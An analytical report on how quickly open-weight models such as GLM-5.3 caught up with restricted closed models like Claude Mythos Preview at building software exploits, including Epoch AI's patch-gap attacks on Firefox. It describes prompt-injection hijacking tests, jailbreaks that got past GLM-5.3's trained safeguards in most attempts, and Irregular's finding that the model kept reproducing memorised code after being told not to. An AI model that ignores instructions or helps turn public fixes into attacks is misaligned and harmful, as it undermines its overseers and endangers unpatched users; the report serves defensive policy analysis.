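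An attacker can try to hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried ever hijacked GLM-5.2, which is good news for defenders who use the model. Attacks that an automated system tailored to each model were more successful, but GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more of them than other open-weight models did, and fewer than the closed American models.

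### Measuring the lag in hours of expert work

A third estimate comes from Lyptus Research, which measured the time horizons of AI models on 291 offensive cyber tasks. GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the time horizon of the best models grew from 30 seconds in 2019 to roughly three hours in early 2026, doubling every 5.7 months since 2024.

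The lag happens to equal the doubling time, so by the formula in the previous section, the best closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as GLM-5 could, or roughly three hours compared with an hour and a half.

The token budget had a larger effect than that. GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up for a lag of several months by giving the model more tokens. One reason to doubt that they do is that GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones even though each run allowed 100 million tokens.

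AISI's own estimate is that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.1 to 5.0 months before Claude Mythos Preview, depending on which single model is left out. At those rates, closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2 times as long as open-weight models can if the lag is four months, and 2.6 to 3.3 times as long if it is seven. So if the open-weight model can manage a one-hour task, the difference between the narrow-task and range results is roughly whether closed models can manage a two-hour task or a three-hour one.

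### Better tooling and lower costs

Government testers used fairly simple set-ups so that they could compare many models on equal terms. Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to simple set-ups, and several independent tests suggest that attackers could get better results from open-weight models than the official scores indicate.

Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested GLM-5.2 on investigating security incidents and finding software flaws. It performed on par with leading American models in both, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These tasks are narrower than a whole attack, and investigation is mainly defensive work, so the results do not contradict CAISI's finding that GPT-5.5 was much better at building exploits.

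*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) describes ten scenarios based on flaws that Lebovic and colleagues found, including one that allowed an account takeover at a large American bank. The flaws are not public, so no developer could have trained a model on them. GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, did better than Opus 4.6 on these scenarios but worse than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. This result is an exception to the pattern of longer lags on private tests, but ten scenarios are too few to overturn that pattern.

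DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 on the same scenarios but approached them differently. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, took the better of the two models' results in each scenario, and this combined score matched Opus 4.7's. The method favours the pair, which had twice the token budget and two attempts at each target, and a second attempt might have improved Opus 4.7's score too. But a real attacker could also try both models, since it is usually obvious whether a break-in has worked. Adding DeepSeek V4 Pro cost little, at $3.57 for one pass through the scenarios, compared with $129.24 for Opus 4.7.

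*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports an even larger effect of tooling. The researchers found all nine flaws in their test with purpose-built tools around the model, whereas the model on its own found none. They consider the objection that the tools took months of work and specialist knowledge, so a typical attacker without a frontier model would still have nothing. They answer that governments worry most about state-linked groups and organised criminals, who can build such tools, and that everyone else can copy the tools after publication.

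A plain test of an open-weight model gives a reasonable baseline for what an unskilled person could do with it this month. That baseline is too low for a well-organised group, and it becomes too low for everyone else once someone publishes better tools.

AISI's figures also show a large difference in price:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 100-million-token range run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
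| 100-million-token range run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| Per narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Per narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

The per-task figures cover only tasks that both models in the comparison solved every time, so they fairly represent the cost of a success but leave out the harder tasks. The range figures give the cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one Opus run, but those runs would be worth little if they all failed at the same step.

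All these amounts are based on developers' advertised prices. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of holding back open-weight releases, notes that AISI did not run the open-weight models through their developers' own services, so actual computing costs may differ. A group with its own servers would pay for hardware and electricity instead. The savings matter most to someone attacking thousands of targets for a small return on each. For a criminal group hoping to extort a large company, even $85 is a trivial expense.

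*Who Does Withholding Delay?* also distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time an attacker needs to obtain an adequate substitute by any route. That time can be longer than the lag, for example if a group needs weeks to set up servers and tools, or shorter if the group gets access to a closed model through someone else's account. AISI and CAISI measured only the lag between releases.

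### The jumps of April 2026

GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had ever recorded. AISI therefore warned against treating the lag as a forecast. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI, and GPT-5.5 soon did so in two of ten attempts. By July, two newer closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, came close to completing the whole attack on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

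The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in late July gave an early indication of how fast open-weight models were following closed ones. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, less than four months after a closed model first did so. The most capable closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with the 11 that CAISI reports for GLM-5.2.

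Kimi K3 was further behind the April models in building exploits. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored higher than Kimi K3 in CAISI's earlier assessment. Small differences on this test may not be meaningful, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in that assessment and 24.4% in the joint one, but such variation is far too small to explain the gap between Kimi K3 and the leaders.

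The percentages also overstate Kimi K3's usefulness to an attacker. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, which accounted for all of Kimi K3's score. The model never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. CAISI found that the most capable closed models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 browser-engine flaws.

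The gap on ExploitBench between the best open-weight score and the leading closed scores grew from 36 points in CAISI's assessment to 44 in the joint test, although Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2. Later evidence also gives little sign that the lag is still shrinking. Barry puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, at the upper end of the range AISI found in July.

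## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: a withheld capability becomes downloadable

In the July tests, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing in a browser engine. Before the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which sometimes did. This skill, building a complete software exploit without human help, had led Anthropic to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, 140 days (4.6 months) later. The two models score about equally on exploit-building tests. Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag range from zero to seven months, mostly because testers chose different tests and measured the lag between different dates.

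### Project Glasswing

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about what Mythos Preview could do beyond finding flaws in programs. The model could turn a flaw into an exploit primitive, a small forbidden ability such as reading memory that the program should protect, and then combine several primitives into a complete attack. Someone with a list of bugs normally needs an expert for those steps, but might not with this model.

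Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview on security tasks. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Every leading developer trains models in these areas, so Anthropic had good reason to expect other developers' models to gain the same skills.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected defenders a head start with the model instead of releasing it generally. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic provided $100 million worth of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

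The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI collected some of the participants' accounts. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare also noted that Mythos Preview could chain minor bugs into a serious exploit. Anthropic feared this skill, but it helped the two companies decide which minor bugs to deal with first.

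These were Anthropic's partners, so they may have been generous. Public records of software flaws offer an independent check. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 8 July described a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after the Mythos Preview announcement and took it as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale.

The 10,000 figure is the number of flaws found, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until a developer has written a fix and users have installed it. In the meantime, a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In April, Chmura (2026) warned in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably increase over the following months. Epoch AI later tested GLM-5.3 on such flaws in Firefox, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working exploits. Counting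 discoveries therefore overstates the value of Glasswing's head start.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks for security checks and further work on safeguards. In Baptista and Chen's Reuters report, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT company noze, the files appeared on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule.

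GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, every improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches an already trained model to carry out tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai put the model in simulated workspaces, gave it long tasks and rewarded it for success. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it also had AI agents build them.

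Some of the tasks trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and it also got better at exploiting them. Z.ai writes that the model's cyber capability developed faster than the company had expected. On ExploitBench, which tests exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2.

Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 since June therefore already had a model that more training could make much better at building exploits. Few had the training tasks or computing power to do it, but a government agency might.

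Z.ai had planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but it could enforce that rule only on its own service. It acknowledged, Axios reported, that it could not control how people modified or used the public weights. The licence adds one security condition, which requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. By 2 September, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, about 441,000 times. Some had also published compressed copies that need less memory.

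### Z.ai's case for wide access

Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced defensive tools, and that a few providers of closed models should not control who gets them. It said it would audit selected open-source projects, give their developers access to a model for defensive work, and add code auditing to its programming product, ZCode. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel.

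One incident from July supports this argument. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because the guardrails of leading American models had hindered its work. Investigators and intruders can need much the same help, so a model that refuses intruders will often refuse investigators too. Glasswing also left out most of the world's small software projects. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release of GLM-5.3, accept that its capabilities can benefit defenders.

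The argument supports wide access more strongly than it supports publishing the weights. Z.ai could have kept the weights private and offered GLM-5.3 to thousands of small teams through its own service, with identity checks. That would not have suited teams that cannot send confidential code to an outside company or that need a model no provider can withdraw. But publishing the weights gave attackers the model on the same day as those teams. Only Z.ai's selected partners had it earlier, by at most 11 days.

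### How well GLM-5.3 builds exploits

Z.ai published results on three cyber tests. In CyberGym, a model must find a known vulnerability in a program's code and confirm it by triggering an error. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
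| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The model card lists the Claude scores under Fable 5, while Baptista and Chen attribute them to Mythos 5. They describe Mythos as a version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, so the underlying ability is much the same.

In the ExploitGym row, each model has six hours per task, but Z.ai adjusted those hours for each model's typical speed, so they don't measure elapsed time. noze also notes that Z.ai lists only GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max as the models it ran on this test. The closed models' results must come from elsewhere, perhaps under different conditions.

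Nobody outside Z.ai had verified these scores when the company announced them, but two governments have since run ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. CAISI reported about 9.8 points out of 16 (61%), and Japan's AI Safety Institute reported 8.34 (52%). The Japanese institute gave the model one attempt per task, while CAISI took the best of three, which probably explains much of the difference. Z.ai's 54.4% lies between the two, so the company does not seem to have exaggerated. The similar scores also suggest that Z.ai's safety work before publishing the weights removed little of the model's ability to build exploits.

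The Japanese institute nearly came to the opposite conclusion. On 2 October it had reported, based on a test of GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. When it ran the same test on GLM-5.3, the model scored 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes the low score to 32 of the 41 tasks, on which GLM-5.3 never called the tool that runs and grades an exploit and so scored nothing, whatever code it had written.

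The institute changed three settings that controlled whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning and whether the software explicitly turned on its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8, included for reference, scored 5.22. The institute could not tell how much each setting had contributed. An attacker who got a result like 0.61 would probably keep adjusting the software, but a tester with dozens of models to evaluate might publish the number.

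The institute also recorded how far each exploit got. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on eight tasks, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. On seven of those eight tasks, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 had never done. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* had cited Kimi K3's failure as a sign that alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. The Japanese result removes most of the support for that view. All 41 tasks, including failures, cost an estimated $679, or about $97 for each case of arbitrary code execution.

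The leading closed models were still well ahead, achieving arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 tasks in the July tests. GLM-5.3's seven successes do not show that it could break into Chrome, because the institute ran the JavaScript engine without the sandbox that isolates it in a real browser. The flaws were also public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of some of them, or even exploits.

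GLM-5.3 did about as well as Mythos Preview. In July, CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, slightly below the 61% it later reported for GLM-5.3. If the July test allowed a different number of attempts, matching the two tests could reverse the order. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne. AsiaOne does not specify the version of Mythos, but Anthropic's post compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Even with 1,000 attempts per model, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

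### Long attacks and the wider range of cyber skills

GLM-5.3 looks weaker on tests of a whole attack. It completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, which draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, coordinated work on several machines and repaired its own tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular. The two sets were not identical, but a difference that large is unlikely to come only from the choice of scenarios.

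*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 was the first closed model in which Irregular saw this kind of progress. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. Irregular's result is compatible with open-weight models lagging further behind closed ones on long attacks than on exploits, as AISI had found for GLM-5.2.

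Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had been helped by code it reconstructed from memory. When Irregular forbade it to reproduce memorised code, it repeatedly did so anyway. Remembering the original code makes a planted flaw easier to spot, but helps much less with a flaw that was already in the original. Closed models also use memorised code, so this probably inflates all models' scores on such tests and is little evidence of which model is ahead.

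Epoch AI's cyber index combines many kinds of test. It is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that covers only cyber security. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list these scores:

| Model | Score on the cyber index | Release or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 | March 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | 160 | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 165 | April 2026 |
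| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 171 | Leading closed models in October 2026 |

On this broader measure, GLM-5.3 scores slightly below Mythos Preview and 11 points below the best closed models of October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests, so differences of two or three points may not mean much. The index and the exploit tests can both be right, because GLM-5.3 seems to have matched Mythos Preview in the skill that Anthropic most wanted to withhold while remaining somewhat weaker in other areas.

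### Safeguards

Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is included when someone downloads the weights.

The training provides little protection. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Irregular tested the officially released weights in 13 offensive scenarios and encountered no refusals.

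An analyst setting an offensive baseline can therefore take GLM-5.3's test scores almost at face value, but Mythos Preview's scores describe what Anthropic and its selected partners could do.

### Why the estimates of the lag differ

CAISI and Epoch AI published lags for GLM-5.3. The results from Z.ai and Anthropic imply two more:

| Assessment | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, CyberGym | Level with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
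| CAISI, September | Leading American models | About 4 months |
| Anthropic, September | Almost level with Mythos Preview | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The zero comes from the choice of test. CyberGym no longer separates strong models well. All eight models in Z.ai's table scored between 77% and 85% on it, and GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead over Mythos 5 could be chance. Open-weight models also seem to have become good at finding flaws sooner than at exploiting them. In June, ten weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. Yet GLM-5.2 did not reach the highest level on any of the Japanese institute's exploit tasks.

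Developers also choose which results to emphasise, and both Z.ai and Anthropic had money at stake. According to KrASIA, Z.ai's shares rose more than 2,000% between its stock market listing in January and late June, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. Delaying a model for safety because it is so capable is good publicity, although the shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement. Anthropic sells competing models at higher prices, and charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, 28 times Z.ai's $4.40 for GLM-5.3. Evidence that a cheap rival lacks safeguards gives customers a reason to pay more and governments a reason to restrict it. OpenAI has a similar interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

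These interests probably affected the emphasis more than the numbers. Z.ai's ExploitBench score is consistent with two government tests, and Z.ai's own table shows its model far behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. Anthropic's capability result puts a much cheaper rival almost level with Mythos. Anthropic's safeguards result suits its business better and so deserves more suspicion, but Irregular's experience is consistent with it.

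The dates explain most of the remaining difference. Epoch AI published its estimate on 16 October and compared the best open-weight model of that day with closed models from six to seven months before. GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for 52 days by then. Subtracting those days gives a lag at release of roughly four and a half to five and a half months, which is much closer to CAISI's four and within the four to seven months that AISI measured for GLM-5.2 by comparing release dates. Epoch AI's longer figure is therefore not evidence that open-weight models fell further behind over the summer.

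The starting date makes an even larger difference. All the lags below end on 25 August:

| Event that starts the count | Date | Lag of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff get a version of Mythos Preview | 24 February | 6.0 months |
| Selected defenders get Mythos Preview | 7 April | 4.6 months |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public | 23 April | 4.1 months |
| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | 9 June | 2.5 months |

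The last two dates come from Epoch AI, which lists the Pro version of GPT-5.5. Which public model first reached GLM-5.3's level again depends on the test. GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on the cyber index, but CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at only 40.7% on ExploitBench. Fable 5 is the earliest public model in these comparisons to score higher than GLM-5.3 on exploit building.

Fable 5's public release gave ordinary customers only limited access to its capabilities. Anthropic took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of Fable 5's release, in a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for about 100 vetted American organisations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Fable 5 also had cyber safeguards that Mythos 5 lacked, so ordinary customers could not freely use the skill measured in the tests. For someone without vetted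 access, GLM-5.3 may have been the first model to offer exploit building at this level without effective restrictions, and in that sense it did not lag behind closed models.

The count from 7 April is most useful to a Glasswing member, because it measures how long the member could work with Mythos Preview before attackers could download something similar. A small software company outside the programme had no such period, and benefited only if a member found and fixed flaws in software the company also used.

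## GLM-5.3 and unshipped Firefox fixes: what a downloadable model did at low cost

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six successive releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The best closed models were much better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits, but that did not protect Firefox users.

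### The patch gap

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so when its engineers fix a flaw, the fix appears in the source code before it reaches users in a new release. This delay is called the patch gap. During it, an attacker can compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong, and attack people who still have the old version.

Turning a fix into an exploit used to be slow, specialised work. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws that already had a fix took a month or more to exploit.

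Mozilla also makes its fixes hard to recognise by describing them in the source code as ordinary improvements and keeping many of the related bug reports private until most users have updated, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. This slows down a person who has to check every change by hand, but it is less effective against a model that can read them all.

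Firefox is one of the better cases, because it downloads updates automatically and only needs a restart. On company computers that use Microsoft's Autopatch service, a Windows fix typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices, and the service forces a restart only on day 11. Mantell and Stewart describe similar delays in phone operating systems and router firmware, where updates can take weeks or months. In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that AI can now find and fix flaws quickly and that deploying the fixes is the hard part left.

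### Epoch AI's attacks on six releases

Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each release, they gave GLM-5.3 that version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information public on the release date, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). They told it to look for fixes that the release did not yet contain. It then worked without help in an offline test environment, where it picked out the security fixes from the other changes, chose which flaws to use and planned the attack.

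To succeed, the model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The attack had to work when the visitor loaded the page, without a click, a download or a request for permission. An attacker with this access could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October (156.0, 156.0.1, 157.0, 157.0.1, 158.0 and 158.0.1). It had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12. Releases averaged about one a week, so an attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would still have had four or five days before the next version came out, and longer against people who were slow to update.

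The published fixes alone were not enough to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, so a flaw in the part that displays a page does not by itself give access to the visitor's files. GLM-5.3 got past the sandbox with a second, unpublished flaw, which KIberblick reports it found again in every attempt. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Epoch AI expects the fix to make similar attacks substantially harder, but it is not known whether they would work against 159.0.

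The researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosted services and presented the task as a security exercise. No provider, including Z.ai, blocked them, and the model never refused. Z.ai had said it would screen risky requests on its own service, so both its system-level safeguards and the model's trained safeguards failed.

### The cost, and the failure against Chrome

The $1,000 is the computing cost of attacking one release once the set-up was in place. In total, Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. Divided among six releases, that is about $17,000 each. A group that had to repeat all this work would pay far more than $1,000 for its first success, but could reuse the set-up for every later release.

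Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on them, roughly the same as on the whole Firefox project. That total is a hundred times the cost of one successful Firefox attack, but it covers all the Chrome attempts, so it doesn't mean Chrome is a hundred times harder to attack. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

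*Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report about GLM-5.3, gives a much lower figure for Chrome, saying that AI assembled a complex exploit chain for $20. Both results could be right if the $20 chain used old, well-documented flaws, since Epoch AI was attacking current software. But the report is another reason not to treat Epoch AI's failure as a firm limit on open-weight models.

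### Mozilla's response

Mozilla had also seen signs that GLM-5.3 could use some fixes to exploit flaws that stronger models had found. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) summarises a post from the end of October in which Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley described the company's plans.

Those stronger models were mostly helping Mozilla, whose engineers have used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since February and have shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. But until users install a fix, it also helps attackers. The closed model has already found the deep flaw, which is the difficult part, so an open-weight model only has to understand the fix.

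Mozilla now ships updates every week, twice as often as before. It also keeps regression tests private until a fix ships. These tests check that an old flaw has not returned, and they can reveal how the flaw worked.

Mozilla's newest idea is to publish fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at different times. Taking over a browser usually requires at least two flaws, one to run code in the process that displays the page and another to escape the sandbox. If Mozilla never has published fixes for both layers waiting to ship at the same time, attackers can learn only one of these two kinds of flaw from its code. Mozilla has not said when it will start.

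Staggered fixes would probably not have stopped Epoch AI's attacks on the most recent releases, because GLM-5.3 found the second flaw itself. The plan will work better if Mozilla has already removed most of the flaws that such a model could find. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) offers some evidence that this is possible, reporting that AI models tried and failed to get round some of the browser's layered defences.

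Epoch AI also recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is hard when many people are involved. In October, the secrecy around a critical fix for PHP, a programming language that many websites use, ended more than six hours early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, quotes Dan Lorenc, whose team had heard only that something was coming in PHP and found the flaw independently the same night. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents similarly found a flaw from a rough idea of it.

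### Anthropic's earlier study of published fixes

Anthropic had studied the same weakness in June, when the strongest model it tested was not available to the public. Xiao and colleagues gave six Claude models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its public models for the test.

The models first had to trigger a crash that occurred only in the unfixed version. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 flaws and Claude Opus 4.8 for 11. The models then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file outside the engine's sandbox. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all of them in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none. The median fix was public for 19 days before it reached users.

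The two studies set different tasks:

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest model tested | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) |
| Target | JavaScript engine on its own | Complete browser |
| Starting point | One security fix, chosen by the researchers | All public changes, with the model choosing |
| Successful attack | Reads a file outside the engine's sandbox | Web page reads a visitor's file and sends it away |
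| Limit | 3 million tokens per trial | 48 hours per attempt |
| Result | 8 of 18 fixes | 6 of 6 releases |

GLM-5.3's perfect score doesn't show that it is better than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's task was harder than Anthropic's because the model had to recognise the useful fixes and attack a complete browser. But it was easier in one important way, because the model could ignore any fix it couldn't exploit, while Anthropic counted every such fix as a failure.

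A simple calculation shows how much this freedom is worth. If a model can exploit each fix with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of exploiting at least one of n fixes is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 18 fixes, so its success rate per fix, q, is 44%. With three fixes to choose from, its chance of at least one success is 83%. Opus 4.8 exploited 2 of 18, or 11%, which gives it a 30% chance with three fixes but a 92% chance with 21. These percentages are only illustrative, because real fixes differ in difficulty and an attack on the whole browser needs more than one step. Still, a much weaker model can make up for its lower success rate if defenders publish enough fixes at once.

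### When a model is good enough for an attack

An attack requires a minimum level of capability. Once an open-weight model reaches that level, attackers can run the attack privately, no matter how far ahead the best closed models are.

Suppose closed models first became good enough for some attack in April. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, so an open-weight model would be good enough between August and November. Defenders would have until then to prepare. A far better closed model released in December would widen the score gap, but the attack would remain just as available.

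The sufficient level depends on the target and can change. Publishing a fix lowers it, because understanding a repair is easier than finding a flaw. Removing other flaws raises it, as Firefox 159.0 probably did. Faster updates also raise it. GLM-5.3 needed 12 to 48 hours, which is fast enough when releases are a week apart. If Mozilla could get every fix to users within six hours, only a faster model would help an attacker, and the closed models' lead would matter again.

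That lead already matters for harder targets. Anthropic also tested its models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without giving them the source code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Opus 4.8 came close several times but built none. Epoch AI did not try this with open-weight models. GLM-5.3 may be closer to Mythos Preview's level than Opus 4.8 was, since it did better than Opus 4.8 on the Japanese institute's exploit test.

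In October, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had built five working exploit chains in laboratory tests, against targets including Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux (The Hacker News, *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows*, 2026). EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* reports that OpenAI's model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. An analyst who used GLM-5.3 as the baseline for every target would miss attacks that only models like these can carry out.

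### One browser, an offline test and an expert team

Epoch AI's result is strong evidence about Firefox in September and October 2026, but weaker evidence about other software. Epoch AI tried two browsers and succeeded against one, and it had refined its set-up on Firefox before the final runs. An attacker should therefore expect a lower success rate against an unfamiliar program.

The attacks on the most recent versions shared the same unpublished flaw, so the six successes are not six independent pieces of evidence. Even if they were, they would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

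The test also left out much of a real attack. Xiao and colleagues note that attackers have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. In Epoch AI's test, the model didn't have to lure anyone to its web page or evade a security team. Organised criminals have experience with these steps, so they would find them less of an obstacle than beginners would.

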